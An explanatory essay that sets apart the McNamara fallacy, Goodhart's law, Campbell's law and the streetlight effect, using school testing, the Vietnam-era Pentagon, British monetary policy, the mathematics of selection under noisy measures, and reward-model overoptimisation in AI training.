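# The McNamara fallacy, Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the streetlight effect: how they differ and why each needs its own remedy

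## Goals, measures and four ways they part

The McNamara fallacy, Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the streetlight effect describe different things that can go wrong when people rely on data, and a remedy for one may not fix another. Yet writers on subjects from education to artificial intelligence (AI) often use the four terms interchangeably, as a general warning against trusting metrics. The first three are named after Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense for much of the Vietnam War; Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote about monetary policy in 1975; and Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who wrote about the evaluation of public programmes in 1976. The streetlight effect is named after a joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there.

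### One school and its reading test

The staff and parents of a primary school want the pupils to learn. That is the *goal*, the thing people really want, and like most goals it has several *dimensions*: reading, arithmetic, music, curiosity and getting on with other children. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, lists life satisfaction, fitness for the job market, intellectual curiosity and informed citizenship among the outcomes people want from education, and adds that these are long-term, hard to measure and often in conflict. So the goal is a loose collection of aims even before anyone measures it, and two parents may weigh those aims differently.

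Every spring the pupils sit a reading test. The score is a *measure*, a number that someone records about some part of the world (other writers prefer "metric" or "indicator"). The school uses it as a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for something people cannot observe directly, in this case how well a child reads. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) gives a similar example, pupils' test scores as a proxy for good teaching, as well as clicks for what users like and arrests for crime.

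The test falls short of the goal in two ways. The score is only a rough guide to reading, and reading is only one part of what the school is for. In this school, music is an *omitted dimension*, meaning a part of the goal that no measure in use reflects. A better reading test would narrow the gap between the score and reading, but it would still leave music unmeasured.

So far the score does no harm. A teacher uses it in April to find out that a child needs help. Then the district announces that it will publish the scores, pay bonuses on them and close schools where they stay low. The score is now a *target*, a measure that somebody has tied to reward, selection or training. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard people push to raise it. A threat of closure creates much more of this pressure than a line in the parents' newsletter.

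### Four faults and a misprint

The McNamara fallacy is treating what nobody measures as if it did not matter. For example, the head teacher might drop music because no test covers it, and after a while stop seeing it as part of the school's purpose.

Something like the McNamara fallacy occurred in American schools after 2002, when the federal No Child Left Behind Act began to hold them accountable for reading and maths scores. The Center on Education Policy's *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools* (2008) surveyed 349 school districts and estimated that 16% of districts had cut art and music since the Act, by an average of 57 minutes a week. More than a third had cut social studies. This is not a pure case of the fallacy, because administrators were under pressure to raise scores and the survey cannot show how much they valued music. Zehr's *Arts Education* (2009) reports a US Government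 Accountability Office study in which most elementary teachers said that arts time had stayed about the same between 2004-05 and 2006-07, while 7% reported a decline and 4% an increase. That comparison began two years after the Act, so it would have missed any earlier cuts. Teachers at schools identified as needing improvement were more likely to report a decline, which suggests that pressure played some part.

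Now suppose the teachers build their lessons around the test, which consists of short passages with multiple-choice questions. They drill that format, and the scores climb faster than the children's reading improves, though nobody has cheated. This is Goodhart's law: a measure that tracked a goal stops tracking it once people optimise the measure.

One way to look for the problem is to compare results with those of a second test that nobody has much reason to teach to. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, uses "test score inflation" to mean gains on high-stakes exams that outpace gains on low-stakes ones, and found a considerable amount of it in several US states. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026), in *Two Watches*, compared later results from the states' own tests, for which schools are held accountable, with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress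 (NAEP), a federal test of a sample of pupils with much lower stakes. Between 2009 and 2024, excluding the pandemic, gains on the state tests were larger by about 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread) every two years, roughly half the gap that earlier studies had found. This gap alone doesn't show that Goodhart's law was at work, because the two tests differ in content as well as in stakes, and *Two Watches* also lists cheating among the possible causes.

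Campbell's law holds that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more they corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it monitors. Some of the staff cheat, for example, by staying behind after the test to rub out wrong answers and fill in the right ones, whereas in the drilled class the answers were the children's own.

This happened in Atlanta. KUNC's *Governor's Report Details Widespread, Organized Cheating In Atlanta Schools* (2011) reports that teachers and principals there changed wrong answers on pupils' answer sheets, and that one teacher told investigators she had cheated because she feared punishment if she did not. The Office of Governor Nathan Deal's *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (2011) reports that 178 people cheated, in 44 of the 56 schools examined, and that 82 of them confessed. The investigators named several causes, chiefly "the pressure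 to meet targets". Thousands of children missed the remedial teaching they needed because their false scores looked fine.

The streetlight effect, which can arise without any of this, is searching where data or tools make it easy when the answer is more likely to be somewhere else. University researchers want to know why so many children at the school have lost interest in learning by the age of eleven. They have ten years of reading scores but no record of the children's interest in anything, so they study reading. The researchers have made the mistake, even if teachers and pupils did nothing wrong. Using the data at hand is not a mistake in itself. Reardon and colleagues also confined themselves to reading and maths, in the two grades for which NAEP has state results, but those data suited their question, which was how the tests compare.

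The fifth and most ordinary possibility is *measurement error*, where a measure is wrong about the very thing it covers. This can happen even when nobody is under pressure and nothing has been left out, as when a misprint in the answer key makes the marking machine count right answers as wrong. In a 2000 case in Minnesota, according to Now I Know's *The Math Test That Failed*, an employee of the scoring company had programmed the key for a maths test incorrectly. The errors came to light through a father who asked to see his daughter's exam. Officials refused for two months, advised him to have her study harder, and gave way only when he threatened to sue. CBS News' *The Test That Failed* reports that nearly 8,000 students may have wrongly received failing grades, including as many as 336 seniors who could not graduate.

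Error can also be random. NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade, so a state's average moves a little depending on which pupils are sampled. Reardon and colleagues estimate that since 2009 only about half of the variation in states' two-year NAEP changes has reflected real change. NAEP is under less pressure than the other test but is noisier, so a school that switched to it would reduce one problem and add the other.

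### The same things in AI

AI developers also work with goals and proxies, and have some terms of their own. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. It might consist of five hundred maths problems with known answers, or programming tasks that count as done when the code passes a set of checks. It is a measure, like the reading test, and it becomes a target when a company chooses or adjusts its models to do well on it.

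A current AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of internal settings, called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts these to improve a score. Thomas and Uminsky point out that the measure is therefore the target by definition, whereas at the school the district had to decide to make it one. In *training on a reward*, the model produces an answer, a scoring rule assigns it a number, called the reward, and the training process adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This repeats, perhaps millions of times. A teacher who drills for a test knows what she is doing, but the training process involves no such knowledge and the model needs no motive. Whatever raised the score becomes more common, whether or not the developers intended it.

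For some tasks a simple program can work out the reward, for instance by checking a sum, but nobody can write such a program to judge the tact of a condolence letter. Developers therefore collect people's judgements of sample answers, often by asking which of two they prefer, and train a *reward model* to predict those judgements. They then use its score to train another model. The score is a proxy for human approval, which is itself an imperfect proxy for the quality of an answer, because people sometimes approve of a confident mistake.

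*Contamination* means that benchmark items or their answers appear in a model's training data, much as a pupil might see an exam paper in advance. It can happen by accident, because developers gather text from the internet in bulk and benchmark questions circulate there. This is closer to the misprinted key. Someone can also do it on purpose to look good in a comparison, which is closer to the altered answer sheets. The score may come out too high in both cases.

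### Why people mix them up

One reason the four ideas are confused is that the same examples are used for all of them, most often school testing. Ravitch (2012), in *What Is Campbell's Law*, writes that Campbell's law explains why high-stakes testing promotes cheating, a narrower curriculum and teaching to the test. The law's wording supports her, since Campbell included distorted activities as well as corrupted numbers. But a head teacher who follows her has one name for altered answer sheets, lost music lessons and drilled passages, and no hint that they might need different remedies. Thomas and Uminsky group similar examples under Goodhart's law, including teachers who alter scores and essay-marking software that cannot judge creativity. Manheim separates the two laws by origin, writing that Campbell looked at how people exploit metrics and Goodhart at inferences that break down when the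 rules change. He then treats both together as "Goodhart-Campbell failure modes", which is reasonable for someone designing better metrics but less helpful to someone whose problem is that no metric covers music.

The faults also occur together. A district that ties jobs to a reading score gives its staff a reason to drop music, to drill pupils and to cheat, all in the same term. The essay-marking software also has more than one fault, so no single law fully describes it. According to Thomas and Uminsky, it relies mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling. It does not measure creativity. Long words are also a poor proxy for good writing once writers use them deliberately, and computer-generated gibberish with plenty of sophisticated vocabulary scores well.

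Popular lists add to the confusion. In *The McNamara Fallacy*, an illustrated newsletter, Jono defines Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the streetlight effect in one line each under the heading "Related Ideas", and presents all three as problems that over-reliance on quantitative metrics quickly leads to. The definitions are sound, but the common cause is harder to accept. The drunk searching under the lamp uses no metrics, and a head teacher can forget about music even in a school where the reading score has no consequences.

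### What the school should do about it

Each of these faults needs a different remedy. If the school has lost sight of music, somebody has to decide that music is part of the goal and give it hours that nobody can take for reading. A music test is one way to protect those hours, though perhaps not the best one. If teachers are drilling, the district can vary the questions, check the scores against a test that nobody prepares for, or lower the stakes attached to the result. If staff have altered answer sheets, someone from outside needs to collect the papers before the staff can get at them, and somebody needs to examine closely what made honest people afraid. The researchers need to find out what interests the children, which will take longer than downloading reading scores. The misprint only requires correcting the key and marking the papers again.

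People who work with tests tend to think first of a better test. A longer reading paper with less predictable questions might well help against drilling, at least for a time. But it would not bring back any music lessons, and if the district trusted the new score more and so attached bigger bonuses to it, the head teacher would have a stronger reason than before to leave music out.

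## The McNamara fallacy: treating the unmeasured as unimportant

Daniel Yankelovich, an American pollster and market researcher, named the McNamara fallacy in "The New Odds", a speech about marketing that he gave to the Sales Executives Club of New York on 15 October 1971. He repeated the argument a month later in the magazine *Sales Management*, and Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* reproduces the magazine's wording. Yankelovich wrote that people faced with a complex problem full of intangibles measure only the aspects that are easy to quantify, either because the others are hard to measure or because they assume the others are unimportant or don't exist.

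He described a slide in four steps and passed judgement on each:

1. People measure whatever is easy to measure. He thought this fine as far as it goes.
2. They disregard what they can't measure, or give it an arbitrary number. He called this "artificial and misleading".
3. They presume that what is hard to measure isn't very important. This is "blindness".
4. They say that what is hard to measure doesn't exist. This is "suicide".

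The first two steps concern what people write down, and the last two concern what they believe. An analyst who leaves staff morale out of a spreadsheet, and tells the director so, has taken the second step but not necessarily the third. The director takes the third step by deciding as if morale made no difference.

Making up a number doesn't avoid the fallacy, since Yankelovich included that in the second step too. A school that rated its music teaching 6 out of 10 on no particular basis would fill a gap in its records without learning anything about the teaching.

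Yankelovich supported measurement and made his living from it. In PBS's *Daniel Yankelovich Interview* he recalls that long interviews with individuals impressed him as a graduate student but told him too little about groups, so he wanted to combine the two. Through the 1960s he surveyed students' changing values, which many people would have called intangible. He also told PBS that people in the twentieth century began by measuring what was easy to measure, and that he knew people who deplored the lack of social statistics to set beside the economic ones. So he didn't object to measuring the easy things first, provided that people remembered what they had left for later.

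### Ford, the Pentagon and the x-factor

McNamara made his name at the Ford Motor Company before he went to the Pentagon. Popular accounts usually connect the fallacy with Vietnam, especially the counts of enemy dead, but Yankelovich's speech was about more than the war. He described a "McNamara method of quantification" whose strengths people had justly celebrated "in business and in government", and called the fallacy one of its weaknesses. According to a comment on the illustrated newsletter Sketchplanations, which cites the magazine article, the name comes from Yankelovich's work with Ford while McNamara was there, not from the war. Most likely, he meant a style of management that McNamara had practised in both places, and he knew it from Ford. He can't have been explaining the American defeat in Vietnam, as is sometimes claimed, because the war was still going on in October 1971.

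Invention & Technology's *The Outsider* reports that McNamara's critics at Ford said he had no feel for the company's cars. He once took home a sporty 1955 Thunderbird and complained about its fuel consumption. Ford men also told how he had "designed" a car purely in numbers, with nothing about how it should look or feel. These stories come from people who were glad to see him go, and fuel consumption is a fair concern. But they illustrate what an intangible might be in the car business, such as whether people would enjoy driving the car.

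In the best-known story from the Pentagon, set in early 1962, McNamara was listing measures for tracking the war when Edward Lansdale, an Air Force brigadier general, told him he needed to add an "x-factor". McNamara wrote it down in pencil and asked what it was. Lansdale said it was the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese people. McNamara erased it and remarked sarcastically that Lansdale couldn't measure it. The story appears in Rufus Phillips's *Why Vietnam Matters*, published 46 years later, so retelling may have embellished the details.

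If the story is accurate, McNamara may well have been right that nobody could measure those feelings at the time, but he was wrong to erase them from the list. Writing "unknown" beside them would have reminded everyone who used the list that it was incomplete. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center quotes one judgement that he "drastically underestimated the Viet Cong's determination" because he didn't understand that some human motives resist quantification. This interpretation is plausible, though other American officials underestimated the enemy without sharing his taste for statistics.

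The journalist David Halberstam tells a more complicated story in *The Best and the Brightest*. In 1964 Desmond FitzGerald, the third most senior man at the CIA, was briefing McNamara on Vietnam every week. After McNamara kept pressing him for more numbers, FitzGerald told him that most of the statistics were meaningless and that the war would be much harder than they thought. McNamara nodded and never asked him for another briefing. FitzGerald had made two complaints. If the statistics were wrong, that was measurement error, and better reporting might have helped. His view that the war would be hard was an experienced official's judgement, and McNamara committed the fallacy if he dismissed it because it had no number attached.

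The idea is slightly older than the name "McNamara fallacy". In 1970 the historian David Hackett Fischer warned his colleagues against what he called the "quantitative fallacy", and many writers now use the two terms interchangeably.

### Two assistants and five points

Suppose that a hospital is choosing between two AI assistants that answer doctors' questions. On a test of accuracy, Assistant A scores 90 out of 100 and Assistant B scores 85. Clinicians who have tried both say that B is better at admitting when it is unsure. Nobody has a number for that, and the purchasing committee chooses A because it scored higher. Its reasoning goes like this:

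1. We have measured accuracy, and A is five points ahead.
2. We have not measured how well either assistant admits uncertainty.
3. So we may give that quality no weight.

Both premises are true, but the conclusion follows only if we also assume that anything unmeasured is worthless. There is no reason to believe this, because whether a number exists depends largely on what is easy to collect and what somebody thought to ask.

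Failing to measure a difference is also not the same as measuring it and finding none. The hospital never gave the two assistants a set of unanswerable questions to see how often each admitted ignorance. If it had, and the rates had been equal, the committee would have had good grounds for setting the clinicians' report aside.

The McNamara fallacy can occur without a target, gaming or inaccurate numbers. At this hospital, the scores are accurate, neither company prepared its assistant for the test, and nobody on the committee earns a bonus for buying the assistant with the higher score. The committee could mark the test again or keep the questions secret and still make the same mistake.

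Suppose B's advantage in admitting uncertainty is worth *d* points on the accuracy test. B is the better choice if *d* is greater than 5. The committee's mistake is to look only at the scores, which in effect sets *d* at zero. Nobody has had to defend that estimate, although it is as definite as 4 or 12.

The committee can judge whether *d* is greater than 5 without a metric for admitting uncertainty. On 1,000 questions like those on the test, A would get about 100 wrong and B about 150. Suppose that a mistake does harm when the assistant states it confidently, but takes only a few minutes to check when the assistant has warned that it is unsure. If A never gives a warning, all 100 of its mistakes do harm. B then does less harm than A as long as it gives a warning with more than 50 of its 150 mistakes, or one in three.

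Clinicians who have used B for a month won't know exactly what share of its mistakes it warns them about, but they may well know whether it's most of them or hardly any. They should also consider how often it expresses doubt about answers that turn out to be right, because an assistant that doubts everything wastes time and teaches doctors to ignore it. If the clinicians can't agree even roughly, the five points may be the best guide left. The committee could then choose A without committing any fallacy, because it asked the question and nobody could answer it.

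### The case for distrusting what has no number

There are good reasons to stick to the scores. People can claim almost anything about a quality that nobody measures. A sales representative whose product came second on the test has an incentive to argue that accuracy isn't everything, and the clinicians may simply like B's polite style.

Some of Yankelovich's associates worried about this. Branding Strategy Insider's *Remembering Marketing Pioneer Kevin Clancy* describes how Clancy, a researcher, gave presentations on why companies should work with Yankelovich's firm. He had watched many marketers make costly decisions on gut instinct and generally fail, which he called "Death Wish Marketing". He thought interviews and description had a role, but that it was a mistake to stop there.

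McNamara also has defenders. *In Defense of Defense Analysis*, published in War on the Rocks, replies to a critic of his economic approach to the Pentagon. It argues that it was necessary to sustain defence spending in peacetime, and that there are many useful ways to measure military efficiency. In his memoir, *In Retrospect*, McNamara still described quantification as a language that adds precision to reasoning about the world. These points may all be true, but they don't address what he should have done with the line he rubbed out.

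The objection justifies discounting the clinicians' opinions. Clancy held that researchers should calibrate what consumers told them instead of taking it literally, and a hospital can do the same with its clinicians. Suppose they say that B's advantage is worth 12 points. A committee that thinks enthusiasts exaggerate by a factor of two will count it as 6 and still choose B. A more sceptical committee might count it as 4 and choose A. Either committee can explain its decision, and the clinicians can try to change its mind with better evidence. No evidence from them could affect a committee whose policy is to give their opinion zero weight.

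The committee can also make the opinions more trustworthy. It might ask the clinicians for their views before showing them the scores, hide which company made each assistant, and ask them to cite specific answers that impressed or alarmed them. These steps don't produce a metric, but they make special pleading harder.

We should probably discount an opinion most when the person giving it stands to gain from it. In 2019 Carmody applied the idea of the quantitative fallacy to the selection of young doctors for specialist training, where ranking applicants by numbers alone leaves out qualities that may matter more in the job. But an interviewer who can reward those qualities can also reward applicants who remind him of himself. A hospital might therefore give its interviewers' impressions little weight because they are poor evidence of an applicant's kindness, without deciding that kindness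 in a doctor matters little.

### What a model or a trial leaves out

Every model leaves something out, so an omission alone doesn't prove that anyone has committed the fallacy. INFORMS's *Good quant, bad quant* (2013) describes a marketing executive who joined a large company and asked how its statistical model of advertising and sales handled digital advertising. The answer was "Digital is out of scope." The model's builders had been unable to include how online and offline advertising affected each other, so they left digital out, although it made up about 30% of the company's marketing budget.

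The story comes from a firm that sold such analysis and stood to benefit from telling it. If it is true, the company had taken Yankelovich's second step but hardly the third, since it was still spending almost a third of its budget on something its model ignored. The risk would come if it used the model to divide up next year's budget. The omission could also distort the model's other figures, because a model without digital advertising may attribute some of the sales it produced to television advertisements running at the same time.

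Rory Sutherland, vice chairman of the advertising agency Ogilvy, thinks marketers take the third step all the time. In a conversation reported by PPC Land (2026), he argued that marketers reward what is easy to count and, without saying so, give everything else, including word of mouth, a value of zero. This is one experienced advertising man's opinion, but he describes the same unstated zero as in the hospital's decision.

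Trials of cancer drugs for solid tumours that have spread often report *progression-free survival*, the time until a patient's tumour grows by a set amount or the patient dies. Tumours usually grow before patients die, so researchers can report this figure sooner than overall survival. In 2012 Christopher Booth and Elizabeth Eisenhauer asked in the title of an article whether progression-free survival was "Meaningful or Simply Measurable?" Patients generally want to live longer and feel reasonably well, but a drug may delay tumour growth without achieving either.

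These two wishes raise different problems. Doctors can measure length of life very accurately, if they wait. A trial that reports tumour growth instead uses a proxy for survival, and researchers can check how well tumour growth predicted survival in earlier trials. Feeling well is harder to measure. Questionnaires for it exist, but a trial that doesn't use them leaves it unmeasured.

Suppose a drug delays tumour growth by three months, but nausea keeps most patients in bed during that time. Even if the three-month figure is correct, a committee that treats it as the whole benefit commits the McNamara fallacy. Following the patients for longer would not fix this, because a date of death contains no information about nausea. The committee would do better to ask the patients whether three months like that were worth having.

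### Papers without a winning score, and harms without a figure

Reviewers at AI conferences face a choice much like the hospital's when they decide which papers deserve publication. A higher benchmark score is an easy merit to check. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that when one rule for judging work dominates a field, it favours the qualities it can measure and sidelines the rest. People easily overlook the loss because the field otherwise seems to be doing well.

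They worry about losing ideas whose value appears only later, often in a different use. They borrow the term *exaptation* from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one function becoming important for another. For example, bones that once helped to work the jaws of early mammals later became part of the middle ear. An idea can find a second use only if somebody preserves it in the meantime.

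Neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI, came close to failing that condition. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, a rival method called support vector machines looked stronger on benchmarks, and researchers shifted their attention to it. Neural networks later overtook it with more data, better training methods and faster chips originally developed for computer graphics. A reviewer in 2003 would have been right that support vector machines scored higher, but the scores contained no information about what neural networks might do on hardware that did not yet exist. Hindsight makes this example look easier than it was, since many other ideas with poor scores in 2003 presumably deserved them.

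Lotfi and colleagues also describe "Generative Adversarial Nets", the 2014 paper that introduced a method in which one neural network learns to produce realistic images by trying to fool another. The paper did not claim that its images were better than those of existing methods, and one reviewer doubted whether it was strong enough. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited works in machine learning. This is a less convincing example of a field blinded by its benchmarks, because somebody evidently valued a promising idea without a winning score.

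Lotfi and colleagues' argument is stronger when applied to AI safety. Whether a photograph contains a bird has a right answer, and after decades of use, researchers have some confidence that progress on such benchmarks means real progress. But people still disagree about what it would mean for an AI system to be safe or aligned with human values, so nobody has been able to establish that existing benchmarks measure safety or alignment. Lotfi and colleagues regard these benchmarks, such as counts of how often a model refuses harmful requests, as genuine progress, but they worry that researchers may settle on them too early and stop looking for whatever else matters.

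Nobody can observe the discoveries that AI researchers failed to make. Lotfi and colleagues concede this and compare the problem to conservation, in which people protect species without knowing which will prove essential. They also point to evidence that AI research has concentrated on a narrower range of themes, while accepting that the cost of computing and the growing role of industry have contributed. This is enough to show that unmeasured promise should count for something, but it gives little idea how much. The fallacy also does not explain all of the narrowing, because a researcher whose career depends on benchmark results may know what an unfashionable idea is worth and still not pursue it.

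They propose that conferences could judge papers in several ways side by side, one that rewards novelty and another that rewards benchmark results, and accept the best papers from each. A new idea with a mediocre benchmark score could then compete for the places set aside for novelty, without a metric for its future usefulness.

Governments have a similar problem when deciding which AI harms to regulate. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2025 essay by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, warns that some harms are much easier to measure than others, so a policy that waits for strong evidence will tend to favour action on those. A regulator can count how often a chatbot reproduces copyrighted text, but would find it far harder to measure whether years of using chatbots make students worse at forming their own opinions. The regulator could reasonably demand more evidence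 before banning something because of the second harm than because of the first. But it can still ask, as the hospital could, how serious the second harm would have to be to justify a cheap precaution, such as paying for a study that follows students for ten years.

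## Goodhart's law: a measure that fails when it is optimised

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England when he formulated his law, originally as a remark about money. In the early 1970s many central banks tried to control inflation by controlling the amount of money in the economy. A narrow count of that money included cash and current accounts, and a broad one added savings deposits. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart explains that each country tended to choose the count that had moved most steadily with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and in most countries the breakdown looked worst for the count that the central bank had chosen.

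At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart said that any statistical regularity people had observed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", and called this "Goodhart's Law". He later described it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and said he had never expected people to use it seriously.

### Money in Britain after 1971

Bank of England research shows the kind of failed prediction Goodhart had observed. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche used data from 1963 to 1971 to predict how much money people and firms would hold, given their incomes, prices and interest rates, and compared the predictions with the next ten quarters. Broad money grew faster than predicted in nine of those quarters, and in eight quarters the error was more than twice the equation's usual error. The equation for narrow money did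 better, with errors that large in only two quarters.

Hacche put most of the blame on a reform in 1971, when the authorities lifted the ceilings on bank lending and the banks gave up their agreements on interest rates. The banks began to compete for large deposits, which counted as broad money, and this gave firms a new reason to hold money that earned interest. When Hacche added the interest rate on these deposits to his equations, they explained the growth of broad money better.

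According to *Britain's Money Supply Experiment, 1971-73*, the Bank and the Treasury were also following unpublished objectives for the money supply from 1971. Savers and firms moved their money because the banks offered better terms. They can't have been trying to defeat a target they didn't know about. A relationship can therefore collapse when someone tries to use it for control, even if nobody is gaming the target.

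The British figures alone don't prove the law. Britain also had an oil shock and a property boom and bust in those years, and Goodhart accepts that some decline was to be expected. His better evidence compares the counts that central banks targeted with the ones they didn't. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* describes a 1985 study by Andersen that made this comparison across a range of developed economies. In each country, the targeted count's relationship with the economy differed from that of the other counts.

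### What Strathern changed

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about the auditing of British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was drawing on Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), which had already turned Goodhart's remark into a rule that every measure which becomes a target "becomes a bad measure". Strathern's example was the upper second, the second-highest class of degree. The more people expect every student to get one, the less it distinguishes between students.

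Goodhart described a relationship between two quantities, such as money and income. Such a relationship can be stronger or weaker, and he said only that it would *tend* to collapse. Strathern's sentence is about a single measure, which stops being good when it becomes a target. Her version is easier to apply outside economics, but it doesn't distinguish degrees of pressure. It applies equally to a target with a small bonus attached and to one that can close a school. It also doesn't specify what the measure is good for. A reading test that can no longer identify the ten best readers may still identify the children who can't read.

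In its strict form, Goodhart's law is a falsifiable claim that a measure was related to a goal and that optimising the measure weakened the relationship. The law does not apply if the measure was bad from the start because it was never related to the goal, or if something else broke the relationship, such as an oil shock or a misprinted answer key.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which optimisation can break the relationship. They often occur together.

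*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. If a district gives prizes to the ten pupils with the highest reading scores, most of the winners will be strong readers, but most will also have been lucky with the passages that day, so they will probably do a little worse on a second test. Any inexact measure has this problem. The central banks had it too, because they picked the measure of money with the best record, and the best record is usually partly due to luck.

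*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes a measure into a range where nobody has checked its relationship to the goal. Among pupils who finish one to five books a month, those who finish more may well be better readers, but a pupil who finishes sixty is probably skimming.

In *causal* Goodhart, the person using the measure changes the conditions that made it work. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a developer who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If the developer builds enough of them in one area, they slow the wind and the model is no longer accurate, even if it was accurate before.

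*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with different aims. In a well-known but possibly untrue story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. Of the variants of Goodhart's law, this one is closest to Campbell's law, which is about people who corrupt the indicators used to judge them.

The first two mechanisms require only selection. The district gets lucky prizewinners by choosing from the top of the list, even if no pupil or teacher has changed anything. Britain's experience with broad money looks mostly causal, because the authorities' reform changed how banks and firms behaved.

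### Why half of a high score may be luck

The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. Let *G* be how good something really is and *M* its measured score, with

M = G + noise.

Suppose *G* and the noise are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone looks through many candidates and picks one with a score of 3. How good should they expect it to be?

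*G* and the noise have the same distribution and play the same part in the sum, so once we know the total, we should expect the same amount from each. The two amounts add up to 3, so each is 1.5. For any score *m*,

E[G | M = m] = m/2,

where the left-hand side means the expected value of *G* among candidates whose score is *m*. If the noise had three times the variance of *G*, the share would fall from a half to a quarter, and a score of 3 would promise only 0.75.

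Anyone who took the score of 3 at face value will be disappointed, but a candidate with a *G* of 1.5 is still better than about 93% of the others. A candidate with a score of 4 would have a *G* of 2 on average, so choosing more strictly keeps helping, though *G* rises only half as much as the score. A buyer who knows this can halve every score to get an estimate of *G* that is right on average.

The correlation between *M* and *G* does get weaker, falling from about 0.71 across all candidates to about 0.30 among the 1% with the highest scores. The measure is much worse at telling these high scorers apart, even though choosing from the top was a good idea. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this the "benign" form.

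### When the largest errors take over

When errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are almost impossible. Other kinds of error have a *heavy tail*, which means that very large errors are rare but common enough to matter.

Suppose a program scores 10,000 answers whose true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 10. Each score equals the answer's true quality, except that a bug adds 100 points to ten answers chosen at random. The average quality of all the answers is 5. If we keep the 1,000 answers with the highest scores, or only the top 100, their average quality is about 9.5. The top 20 average only 7.5, because the bug put half of them there. The bug put all of the top ten there, so their average is about 5, the same as if we had chosen them at random. Yet across all 10,000 answers the correlation between score and quality is 0.67, nearly as high as in the bell-curve example.

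El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the same thing happens when the errors follow a power law, a large family of heavy-tailed distributions, provided that the goal has a fixed maximum and the errors are independent of it. As selection becomes stricter, the goal rises, then drops sharply and ends up where it would have been without any selection. Only candidates with a huge error can pass very strict selection, and a poor candidate is almost as likely to have one as a good candidate. With errors of an intermediate kind, the goal levels off below its maximum, and further optimisation wastes effort but does no harm.

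How a measure's errors are distributed can matter far more than how well the measure correlates with the goal. Suppose the correlation is 0.99, which would be excellent for most tests. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule, if the errors follow a power law, selecting more strictly than the top 14% may already be counterproductive. If the errors follow a bell curve, their formula implies that the measure stays useful until we select only about one candidate in fifty billion.

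Heavy tails can also make a measure more reliable at the highest scores, if the goal has a heavier tail than the errors. For example, if a few research papers are worth a thousand times as much as the rest and reviewers make only moderate mistakes, a paper with an extremely high score is probably one of those few.

All of these results assume that the errors have nothing to do with the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped that assumption and found a worse case, in which the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest. Optimising the measure then drives the goal down to its minimum. They distinguish four outcomes:

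| Outcome | What happens to the goal as the measure is pushed to its limit | One case where it happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | It reaches its maximum, and the measure stays informative | The goal has a heavier tail than the errors |
| Benign | It reaches its maximum, although the correlation fades to zero | The goal and the errors both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more |
| Weak | It stays below its maximum | The goal has a fixed maximum and independent power-law errors |
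| Strong | It falls to its minimum | The largest errors occur where the goal is lowest |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" more loosely, for any case where further optimisation does harm. The example with the bug is therefore strong by their definition, though only weak by the one in the table.

They also simulated a simple system that recommends content to a user. The measure was the user's estimated satisfaction, but it underestimated how far people's tastes drift towards what they have already seen. Among 100,000 versions of the system, the highest true satisfaction score was 56,539. The version with the highest estimated satisfaction had a true score of 986, even though the correlation between estimated and true scores was 0.8. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple example isn't compelling evidence about real systems. It does show that choosing the version with the best score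 on a measure can give a very poor result, even when the measure correlates strongly with the goal.

### Reward models

AI developers optimise proxies much harder than a school district can. In the classic experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested how the quality of a language model's answers changes as training raises their score from a reward model, which predicts human approval. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised answers against these proxies.

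One of their methods was *best-of-n*, which means generating *n* answers and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest. The other was *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts the model itself to earn more reward. In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the score from the large model rose at first and then fell. For best-of-*n*, the large model's score closely followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

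where *d* measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. The number α describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. The score peaks when *d* is α/2β and is back where it started when *d* is α/β. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more judgements, generally gave better results before the decline.

The benign case can't explain a curve that turns downwards. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the data a proxy is trained on, the proxy learns to reward length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data. The experiment is now four years old and its judge was a model, so we can't tell from the curves exactly when human readers would have noticed a decline.

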